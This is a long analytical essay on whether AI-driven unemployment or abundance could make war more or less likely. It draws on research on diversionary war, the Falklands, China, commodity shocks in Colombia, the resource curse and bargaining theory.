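Job losses could also lead to a foreign confrontation even if nationalists don't win an election. In a *diversionary conflict*, a leader starts a confrontation abroad to win support or distract from trouble at home. A leader of any party, or a dictator, might be tempted to do this.

The think tank FPRI (2017) recalls two famous examples. Around the start of the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russia's interior minister reportedly said that the country needed "a little, victorious war" to hold off revolution. Russia lost, and a revolution began in 1905. In August 1998, US President Bill Clinton admitted to an affair with a White House intern, and three days later his administration announced air strikes on suspected terrorist sites in Sudan and Afghanistan. Many observers called the strikes a diversion, but terrorists had just bombed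 two American embassies, so Clinton had a reason to strike anyway. Leaders in suspected cases often have both a problem at home and a real quarrel abroad, which makes it hard to tell which one led them to act.

### How the gamble works

The theory runs as follows:

1. Unrest makes a leader likely to lose office.
2. A foreign crisis would improve the leader's chances. People tend to feel closer to their own group when outsiders threaten it, so they may put aside their complaints and "rally around the flag." The leader can also blame the foreign enemy for failures at home.
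3. The leader provokes a crisis, even one that will probably go badly.

Political scientists call the last step *gambling for resurrection*. As Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, explain, a leader who expects to lose power soon has very little time in office left to lose, so even a small chance of victory can make a war attractive. If leaders care only about staying in office, they should start a crisis when:

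> (chance of success × chance of staying after success) + (chance of failure × chance of staying after failure) > chance of staying without a crisis

Suppose an unpopular president has a 20% chance of staying in office. Starting a foreign crisis would raise that chance to 70% if it succeeded and cut it to 5% if it failed. If the crisis has a 40% chance of success, his overall chance of staying is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31%, so starting one improves his chance even though it will probably fail. A popular president with an 80% chance of staying has more to lose. If success would raise her chance to 95% and failure would cut it to 20%, a crisis with the same 40% chance of success would lower her overall chance to 50%.

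The rule accounts only for staying in office. A leader who cares about soldiers' lives, or who expects prison after a defeat, would need better odds. It also matters whether people rally behind the leader, and Chiozza and Goemans describe the evidence for this as decidedly mixed. A rally can also fade quickly. George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89% after the Gulf War in early 1991, and he lost the presidential election in November 1992. Job losses from AI could easily outlast a rally that short.

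Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, points out that elections rarely remove dictators but coups often do, so dictators have to impress the people who could carry out a coup or prevent one. Mass unemployment would then tempt a dictator to start a conflict abroad mainly if it made his generals and officials restless.

### Why there may be nobody to fight

Foreign governments can also see the unpopular president's poll ratings. A likely target can deny him a good pretext by withdrawing a patrol, postponing a territorial claim or offering a small concession, and an unprovoked attack is less likely to win over the public. If his chance of success falls from 40% to 15%, starting a crisis gives him about a 15% chance of staying in office, compared with 20% without one. He needs at least a 23% chance of success for starting a crisis to be worthwhile.

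*Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* used two databases of events between the United States and its rivals to test whether likely targets behave differently when American leaders have a reason to divert attention from problems at home. It found qualified support for this claim.

When rivals avoid confronting troubled leaders, the historical record is harder to interpret. If these leaders start few conflicts, they may not want them, or they may want them but lack the opportunity. The two explanations lead to the same forecast only as long as rivals keep avoiding confrontation. A rival could instead take advantage of a government busy with riots.

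### What happened when leaders were insecure

Chiozza and Goemans tested the theory on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. They followed leaders instead of countries because a country can have two leaders in the same year. In 1953, for example, both Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower served as US president, and Eisenhower decided to start a crisis with Guatemala.

A leader at risk of losing office may start a crisis, but a crisis may also raise a leader's risk of losing office. To separate these effects, the researchers first used other information to estimate each leader's risk of losing office and risk of starting a crisis. They then used those estimates to see how each risk affected the other.

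The results contradicted the theory at both steps. Leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, and leaders with a higher risk of a crisis were more likely to lose office. Other researchers had already suggested that secure leaders can risk a conflict because they can survive a defeat. One study that Chiozza and Goemans cite found that democracies were more likely to become involved in wars early in the electoral cycle, when the next vote was far away. Chiozza and Goemans also suggest that democracies start fewer crises partly because their leaders are more likely to lose office.

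However, their data don't identify the opponent, so they can't account for a shared border or the balance of military forces. The analysis also treats the risk of losing an election like the risk of being overthrown by a crowd. Another study of individual leaders, covering European and North American states, found that those who took part in disputes short of war improved their chances of staying in office. Its suggested explanation is that leaders choose their fights well. If so, starting a fight out of desperation wouldn't bring the same benefit.

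Studies of economic growth are more relevant to job losses, but their results differ. *Does the Diversionary Use of Force Threaten the Democratic Peace?* (John Oneal and Jaroslav Tir, 2006) examined pairs of countries from 1921 to 2001 and found that slow growth made democracies, but not autocracies, more likely to start deadly disputes. The effect was too small to undermine the general pattern that democracies rarely fight each other. *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Charles Boehmer, 2010) found that between 1875 and 1999, several years of fast growth made countries more likely to become involved in violent conflicts, apparently because their leaders felt strong enough to answer a challenge with force. Growth did not have the same link to starting disputes in general. Both results can be true, because the 2010 finding is mostly about countries that fight back rather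 than those that start deadly disputes.

The theory may also hold only under certain conditions. Zhang's *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis* examines territorial and similar disputes, mainly in the Americas, between 1962 and 2001, and finds that countries with moderate unrest were the most likely to start a militarized conflict. Leaders facing little unrest don't need a diversion, and those facing a great deal may need the army at home. If the risk of conflict rises and then falls as unrest grows, a study that tests only for a linear relationship could easily find no effect. *Democracy and Diversion* argues that the type of government also matters. Parties in a coalition share the blame for a weak economy, so their leader has less reason to seek a conflict abroad.

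Researchers have tested so many conditions, and measured trouble at home in so many ways, that some studies would find diversion by chance. A large general effect is unlikely, because studies would probably have found it more consistently. A smaller effect in some countries remains possible.

AI might bring mass unemployment during a boom, and none of these studies tested the effect of that combination. A government in that position would have both angry voters, which concerned Oneal and Tir, and a growing economy, which concerned Boehmer.

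### The Falklands and Cyprus

Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982, three days after people demonstrated against the government in Buenos Aires. Britain retook the islands in June, and the military lost power the following year. The war became the standard example of a diversionary conflict, which leaders start to distract people from problems at home.

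Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, reexamined the Falklands War and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain these cases most easily. He found surprisingly little support for it in either case, so diversion probably explains even less elsewhere. Turkey had an obvious reason to act in Cyprus. Five days before the invasion, officers backed by Greece's military government had overthrown the island's president, aiming to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey's coalition government was weak at the time, but it didn't create the crisis.

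The evidence on the Falklands is now much better. After the war, an Argentine commission questioned the people responsible in secret and under oath, and the government declassified the transcripts in 2012. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019) used them in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* to check when the ruling junta decided to invade. Three admirals testified that the decision dated from late December 1981, when General Leopoldo Galtieri became president. The junta formalized it on January 5, at least two months before the domestic situation worsened. It had planned the landing for May 15 but brought it forward to April 2 because of an unplanned escalation on the island of South Georgia.

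The junta also made no preparations to win over the public. The secretary of intelligence, who would have organized any propaganda, learned of the invasion on the night of the landing, and the economy minister found out the next morning. The junta had taken a similar risk in December 1978, when it was near the peak of its popularity because the economy was recovering and Argentina had won the soccer World Cup that summer. It sent ships to seize disputed islands from Chile, and only a storm stopped them.

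This is strong evidence that the March protests did not cause the invasion, but weaker evidence that domestic politics played no part. The officers had just lost a war and had good reason to tell investigators that they had acted for the nation and not to save themselves. Argentina was also in a deep recession in 1981, so the junta could have expected unrest before the protests began. Recent historical work suggests that Galtieri agreed to the invasion in return for the navy's support for his presidency. If so, he did use a foreign conflict to gain office, but by winning the support of a few admirals rather than the public. This is closer to Powell's account of dictators than to the idea of a rally.

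### How China has responded to unrest

Commentators worry most often about China, because it has nuclear weapons, a claim to Taiwan and an economy that depends heavily on industry. In an earlier article, Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial compromises. He also found that its leaders were more likely to compromise when rebellions or crises of legitimacy threatened the regime. After a revolt in Tibet in 1959, for example, China reached border agreements with Burma and Nepal.

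A government struggling to control a border region has a good reason to make peace with the country across the border, which can stop rebels from crossing and refuse to shelter them. But neighbors could do little about unemployment in cities like Shanghai, so AI job losses would give China less reason to compromise than a frontier revolt did. China's unsettled disputes also include Taiwan and several groups of islands, where fighting could draw in the United States.

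In *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023), Fravel argues that China's leaders have seldom or never started a conflict simply to distract the public, even when the country was in crisis, partly because the state controls protests and public opinion more than other governments do. He thinks the greater danger is that leaders who feel weak will overreact to challenges from abroad. China's 1962 war with India fits this description. China was recovering from a catastrophic famine, and its leaders believed India was exploiting their weakness and encouraging resistance in Tibet.

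*The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li, 2023) examines how Chinese officials responded to strikes when a fall in export growth between 2013 and 2015 left people with less work. Like the studies of the China shock, it uses a shift-share design, which predicts how badly the slowdown would hit each prefecture from the goods it had exported before. Harder-hit prefectures had significantly more strikes. Their governments then emphasized stability more in their annual reports and directed more money to public security and social programs. The central government was more likely to replace the local party secretary where there were more strikes than expected from the slowdown.

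Local officials cannot start wars, so this is not a direct test of diversion. But it shows that the regime had other ways to respond to unrest that were much less risky than war. Police and welfare payments might not be enough if AI displaced workers in every prefecture at once, because the central government could no longer use money from healthy regions to help the few in trouble.

### Would AI-driven unrest be different?

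In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of the policy institute RAND include diversionary war among six possible causes. In this scenario, AI produces economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to deflect people's frustration by attacking another country. The researchers conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

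Of these reasons, nuclear deterrence matters most for diversionary war. The unpopular president's gamble makes sense only because the most he can lose is an office he would probably lose anyway, but a nuclear war could kill him and most of his voters. He might still provoke a much weaker country, or start a confrontation with a nuclear rival that he expects to keep limited. The RAND argument is therefore more convincing about a deliberate major war than about small clashes that could grow.

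Mass job displacement has also never hit several nuclear powers at the same time. The Great Depression hit most of the great powers together, but before nuclear weapons existed. The 2008 financial crisis hit most of the nuclear powers, but US unemployment peaked at 10% and then fell. The leaders in Chiozza and Goemans's data mostly faced trouble that their rivals did not share.

Unrest in two rival countries at once could make a confrontation between them more dangerous. Rivals can usually avoid a clash with a troubled leader by making a small concession, but if both leaders are in trouble, each may fear losing power by backing down. Fravel's warning about overreaction also becomes more worrying when both governments feel weak, because each might see the other's routine patrol as a challenge. A conflict could then start even if neither leader wanted a diversion.

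Trouble at home in both countries could also make conflict less likely. Both governments would need their money and security forces at home, and both might want help with the same problem, such as taxing AI companies that operate across borders. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to be less confident in the historical evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

### A large increase in a small risk

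Even if AI-driven unrest made war much more likely, the chance of war in any one year could remain small. If two nuclear-armed rivals had a 0.2% chance of going to war in a normal year, and unrest in both countries raised that by half, the chance would be 0.3%.

| | Normal years | Years of unrest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war in one year | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Chance of at least one war in 20 years | 3.9% | 5.8% | 1.9 points |
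| Expected deaths per year, if a war would kill 100 million people | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |

The chance of war in the coming year would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. That increase is equivalent to an average of 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the number of people who die on American roads, although the deaths would all occur in a single year and most years would have none.

A risk that is already low also has more room to rise than to fall. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay about AI's overall effect on the risk of nuclear war, offers, only as a starting point, the rough guess that a tenfold decrease is about as likely as a tenfold increase. With the numbers above, the yearly risk would go from 0.2% to either 0.02% or 2%. The average of those two outcomes is about 1%, five times the original risk. But nothing in the research on diversion suggests that unrest could multiply the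 risk of war by ten.

History is a poor guide to whether a 50% increase in risk is realistic, because nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. Over 75 years, five pairs of rivals would fight an average of 0.75 wars if each pair's yearly risk were 0.2% and 1.1 wars if it were 0.3%, a difference too small for any study to detect reliably.

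## Whether abundance would make conflict less likely

The technology that displaces workers could also make the world far richer, and rich countries rarely fight one another. If AI brings abundance, the dangers from nationalism and unrest might shrink. This optimistic case has four premises:

- Richer people have more to lose from a war.
- An extra good matters less to someone who already has plenty, so fewer things are worth fighting over.
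- In a growing economy one group can gain without another losing, which makes politics less bitter.
- Conquest pays less when wealth comes from knowledge and trade instead of land.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000 a year, would then pass $12,000 in ten years, close to China's present level. But Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI favors peace in the way it favors health, because conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides.

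### Growth, tolerance and trade

The economist Benjamin Friedman defended the third premise in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). People judge their standard of living against how they used to live and how others live. When most people live better than they used to, he argues, they worry less about who is ahead and become more tolerant of immigrants and minorities. When incomes stagnate, they can feel successful only by doing better than others.

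Friedman's evidence comes mostly from the history of a few Western countries, and he concedes that the Great Depression was a large exception, since in the United States it led to the New Deal rather than a turn against outsiders. If he is right, people grow calmer when their own living standards rise. An AI boom that doubled output but left the typical family's income flat would not have this effect, and neither would a very rich economy that had stopped growing.

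The classic source for the fourth premise is *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), in which the political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued that states can prosper by seizing territory or by trading, and that trade had become the better choice. West Germany and Japan grew rich by exporting after 1945, when their wars of conquest had left them in ruins. But although trade gives states more to lose from war, it doesn't rule war out. Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though the European Union was its biggest customer.

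Conquering an industrial economy can also be profitable. Another political scientist, Peter Liberman, showed that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal of wealth from occupied western Europe, where most people kept working. Programmers are harder to exploit than factory hands because they can emigrate or quietly do bad work. AI could remove this protection. If machines do the work, much of a country's wealth will be in data centers, power plants and chip factories, which stay where they are. The defenders could still delete the software, and chip factories need constant supplies from abroad, so an invader might gain very little. Even so, a state might attack such sites just to keep a rival from using them.

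### The capitalist peace

Democracies have seldom fought each other. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke tested whether markets, rather than democracy, were the reason. He used data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 to estimate how the chance of a militarized dispute varied with democracy, trade, income, openness to foreign capital and how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations. Once he accounted for the economic measures and UN voting, democracy no longer had a detectable effect, while openness to foreign capital was associated with fewer disputes.

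Gartzke argues that open markets reduce conflict by letting leaders prove they are serious without fighting. If a president threatens war and investors pull out their money, the threat has already had an economic cost, so the other side has reason to believe it and make a deal. Higher income had a more limited effect, reducing disputes between neighbors but not between distant countries, perhaps because rich states can afford to send forces far from home.

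Allan Dafoe reanalyzed the data in 2011 and found that democracy's effect had disappeared because of doubtful statistical choices, such as how the model handled the time since a pair's last dispute. With better choices, the data again showed democracies fighting each other less. In later work, Gartzke got results similar to his original ones using data on international crises, which leave out many small clashes that national leaders never ordered. Neither dataset can establish whether open markets cause peace, since countries at peace also find it easier to open their markets. Many of the rich, open countries were also American allies during the Cold War and had a common enemy.

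This evidence is also hard to apply to AI because every rich market economy in the data employed a large share of its adults. Some political scientists think this kept the peace, because people who live by contracts with strangers, including employment contracts, come to value the law and other people's prosperity. If they are right, a country that AI made rich but that employed few adults could lack what made earlier rich countries peaceful.

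### When growth makes fighting more attractive

Whether growth discourages violence depends partly on who receives the gains. Suppose output doubles from 100 to 200 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages stay at 60, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 140. Workers then have no more income to lose by fighting than before, but there is much more for someone to seize.

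Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, turned this idea into a model of an economy in which people can either work or live by taking what others produce. The taking can be anything from stealing car stereos to a guerrilla army's "taxes." It works as follows:

1. Firms pay wages to workers and returns to the owners of capital, such as machines or mines.
2. People who fight take a share of all this income and divide it equally. More fighters take a larger share, but each additional one adds less.
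3. People switch between work and fighting until both pay the same.
4. Higher wages draw people out of fighting, because a fighter gives up more pay. Higher returns to capital draw people in, because they make the prize larger.

For example, suppose there are 100 people and 100 machines. Each worker earns 10, and each machine earns 6 for its owner. Fighters take a share of output equal to their number divided by (150 + their number), a formula from one of the economists' examples. With 10 fighters and 90 workers, output is 90 × 10 + 100 × 6 = 1,500, and the fighters take 10 ÷ 160, or 6.25% of it, which is about 9.4 each. Workers lose the same 6.25% of their wage and also end up with about 9.4, so nobody gains by switching roles.

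| | Wage | Return per machine | Fighters | Output | Worker's pay after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 10 | 6 | 10 | 1,500 | 9.4 |
| Wages and returns both rise 20% | 12 | 7.2 | 10 | 1,800 | 11.3 |
| Only wages rise | 12 | 6 | 0 | 1,800 | 12.0 |
| Returns rise much more than wages | 11 | 8.8 | 30 | 1,650 | 9.2 |

In the last row, output and wages are both 10% higher than before, but the number of fighters has tripled and workers take home less. The amount of fighting depends on the ratio of returns to wages, so growth that raises both equally doesn't change how much fighting there is.

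In a more extreme example, Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that progress in a capital-intensive industry can cause so much fighting that even the owners of capital end up poorer. This can happen even if the new technology doesn't replace workers, but it happens more easily if the technology does replace them, as AI might.

The model also implies that a wage subsidy would reduce fighting, because people get it only if they work, but that an equal payment to everyone would not, because fighters receive it too. This is a reason to doubt that sharing AI's gains through a basic income would reduce fighting by itself. However, the model leaves out resentment, and people might be less willing to attack a system that gives them a fair share.

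Its key assumption is that fighting requires more labor, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. That is true of a guerrilla war fought with rifles, but it would not be true of a war fought mainly by autonomous drones, because unemployed men would be of little use to either side as recruits.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) tested both halves of the model on Colombia's civil war. Coffee takes a lot of labor to produce and oil takes little, so by the model's logic a rise in the coffee price should reduce violence and a rise in the oil price should increase it. The paper compared violence in municipalities that produced more or less of each good as world prices changed between 1988 and 2005.

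The published version of the study, from 2013, reports that the price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places without coffee, the fall led to:

- 18% more guerrilla attacks
- 31% more attacks by right-wing paramilitary groups
- 22% more clashes
- 14% more deaths

Wages and working hours also fell more where farmers grew more coffee. Paramilitary groups reportedly paid more than the minimum wage, so joining one became a better alternative to farm work.

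The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14% in oil-producing municipalities. The higher price brought local governments more oil revenue, and armed groups tried to take it. They kidnapped politicians, and the mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of over half their budgets. Thieves also drilled many holes in the main pipeline.

Dube and Vargas found the same contrast in other exports. Violence fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose, and increased when the prices of coal and gold rose. They also checked satellite images and found no shift from coffee to coca, the raw material for cocaine. The direction of the effects is therefore fairly secure, but their size is less certain because the 2008 draft attributed increases of only 4% to 8% to the same fall in coffee prices.

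Evidence from other countries supports the Colombian finding on coffee better than the one on oil. *Civil War and Commodity Price Shocks* (2020) found that falling export prices caused civil wars to break out in sub-Saharan Africa and in larger countries elsewhere. The effect was strongest for farm, forest and fish products, and not significant for minerals, oil and gas. That doesn't contradict the Colombian oil finding, because an oil boom might intensify an existing war without starting a new one.

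### Countries that lose the work and don't receive the profits

India and the Philippines earn much of their foreign income by doing office work for companies abroad, from programming to answering customers' calls. If American software takes over this work, wages there will fall and the profits will go mostly to the United States. In the model, this resembles the fall in coffee prices. People would give up less income by fighting, although there would be no new local wealth to fight over.

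Dal Bó and Dal Bó suggest that rich countries could reduce violence in poor ones by opening their markets to labor-intensive goods. Replacing a call center in Manila with software has much the same effect as closing a market. However, call-center workers are mostly educated and live in cities, while Colombia's armed groups were recruiting farm workers in places already at war. Job losses in Manila seem more likely to lead to emigration, protest or crime than to a guerrilla war. The danger would be greater if they also cut off the money that these workers send to relatives in poor rural areas with active rebels.

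Countries that supply minerals for AI hardware could have the opposite problem, closer to Colombia's oil boom. In 2024 the M23 rebels in eastern Congo captured Rubaya, a major source of ore for tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and began to tax the trade. Demand from data centers accounts for only a small part of such mines' value, but an AI boom would make them more valuable to armed groups without creating many jobs for people who might otherwise fight.

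Amodei recognizes part of this problem. He notes that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialized, and he lists corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles. For his dream scenario to happen, poor countries must therefore gain more from AI than they lose in work, and those gains must reach people through governments that often keep them.

### The intelligence curse

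Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that a rich country could also come to resemble an oil state. An oil state's government lives on *rents*, which are income from owning a scarce asset, such as oil, land or computing capacity, rather than from working. It has much less reason to educate people and keep them healthy than a government that lives on taxes from workers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on most countries, because companies and governments would earn their money from machines that don't need schools or hospitals.

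Oil has affected countries differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, 109 infants per thousand still died in 2010. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, put the proceeds into a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

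Rents therefore give rulers the option of neglecting people, and institutions influence whether they take it. Drago and Laine accept this but think few countries could imitate Norway. Their argument is strongest for dictatorships. People in a democracy keep their votes when they lose their jobs and can use them to demand a share of the profits. Taxes on corporate profits brought in only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so most of these governments still depend heavily on people who work and spend. A large rise in that percentage would be an early sign of the change Drago and Laine fear.

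It is less clear that neglect would lead to war. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, which draws the same analogy, quotes a World Bank finding that poor countries that depend heavily on raw materials have a substantially higher risk of violent conflict. But its example of a ruler who hires security forces with oil money shows that resource income can also be used to suppress a revolt. In several Gulf monarchies, the threat of revolt pushed rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat, which could leave people poor and unable to revolt.

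Rents may matter more for war between states, because a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can fight without asking them to pay. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that oil states were especially likely to start conflicts when their leaders had come to power through a revolution, as Saddam Hussein had in Iraq. Oil money freed these leaders from restraint at home, but it did not make cautious leaders aggressive.

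One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that it assumes AI will stop improving once it can do every job. There is no reason to expect progress to stop at that point, and an AI that capable could also design weapons. Continued progress would make a stable world of neglected citizens less likely, but this is hardly reassuring, because it would also keep changing the balance of power between states.

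### Why a richer world could still fail to strike a bargain

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth an average of 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so each would accept any settlement that gives it at least 40. If each side would instead lose 30, because richer people have more to lose, fighting is worth only 20, and both would accept any split from 20–80 to 80–20. In this respect, Fearon's account supports the optimists, since abundance makes a bargain easier to find.

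States may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength, which is easy when the decisive technology is secret software. They may also fight because a state can't be held to its promises once it becomes stronger. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and AI weapons will soon raise one state's chance of winning from 50% to 95%. Once it has the weapons, that state could expect 95 − 10 = 85 from a war and would refuse any settlement worth less. Its rival could therefore get at most 15 by waiting, but could expect 50 − 10 = 40 by attacking now. The rising state would promise an even split to prevent the attack, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had the weapons.

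| Cost of war to each side | Rival's expected gain from attacking now | The most it can hope for by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | 30 |

The rival has reason to attack whenever the shift in power, here 45 points, is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Doubling the cost of war from 10 to 20 wouldn't prevent this, but slowing the shift would. If power shifted by 5 points a year over nine years, the rival would lose little by waiting another year, and the two sides could adjust their bargain gradually.

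How much the cost of war deters a country also depends on what the country could gain by winning. If the leader in AI could control most of the world's future wealth, abundance would raise both the cost of fighting and the value of winning. Nuclear weapons, which make a deliberate major war unlikely, would still discourage an attack as long as both sides believed that AI could not disable them.

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the technology's benefits with countries that support it, until its adversaries found it better to join than to compete. He favors this because he considers AI in the hands of a dominant dictatorship too dangerous to risk. But an adversary would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing after it had become strong enough to stop. Before then, the adversary would have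 a reason to sabotage the coalition's data centers or cut off its chips. The offer would be more believable if the coalition handed over something it couldn't easily take back, such as computing hardware on the adversary's soil, though that would also reduce the coalition's lead.

### What stays scarce

AI could make food, medicine and software plentiful, but only one country can be the most powerful. Many people care about rank in their private lives too. In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were hardly typical, but their answers suggest that a general rise in income would not satisfy everyone who feels they have lost status.

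Particular pieces of land also stay scarce, however much an economy produces. Jerusalem cannot be duplicated, and China's claim to Taiwan does not rest on a shortage of farmland. A richer state could offer its rival more money to give up a claim, as the United States paid Russia for Alaska, but such offers can backfire. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and co-authors reported experiments with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Among participants who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding a material benefit to a proposed compromise increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced both.

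Security can stay scarce even when goods are abundant, because protecting one country can make another feel less safe. A missile defense, for example, makes a neighbor's missiles less useful, so the neighbor builds more of them. Abundance would let both countries afford a longer arms race. Boehmer's study of fast-growing countries suggests that getting richer doesn't always make a state more cautious.

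### The order in which things happen

Abundance is most likely to reduce conflict if most people's incomes rise, governments still depend on their citizens, and no state gains strength faster than its rivals can adjust. The capitalist peace developed among countries that mostly met the first two conditions. All three conditions could hold in a future with AI, for example if ordinary people owned a large part of the AI industry and the leading countries could verify limits on its military use.

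The dangerous changes may come before the benefits reach most people. A company can replace workers, or an army adopt a new weapon, well before a legislature agrees on how to tax and share the gains. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes the period before abundance as a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable." Even for health, the area he is most hopeful about, Amodei guesses that about half of AI's benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI.

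If the transition to abundance raises the risk of war, a lower risk afterwards would take a long time to offset the increase. Suppose the yearly risk of a major war is normally 0.2%, doubles to 0.4% during a 15-year transition, and then falls to 0.05%. The transition adds about 3 percentage points to the total risk, and each year of abundance afterwards removes 0.15 points, so offsetting the increase would take 20 years. A war during the transition could also destroy the chip factories and power plants needed to produce the abundance.
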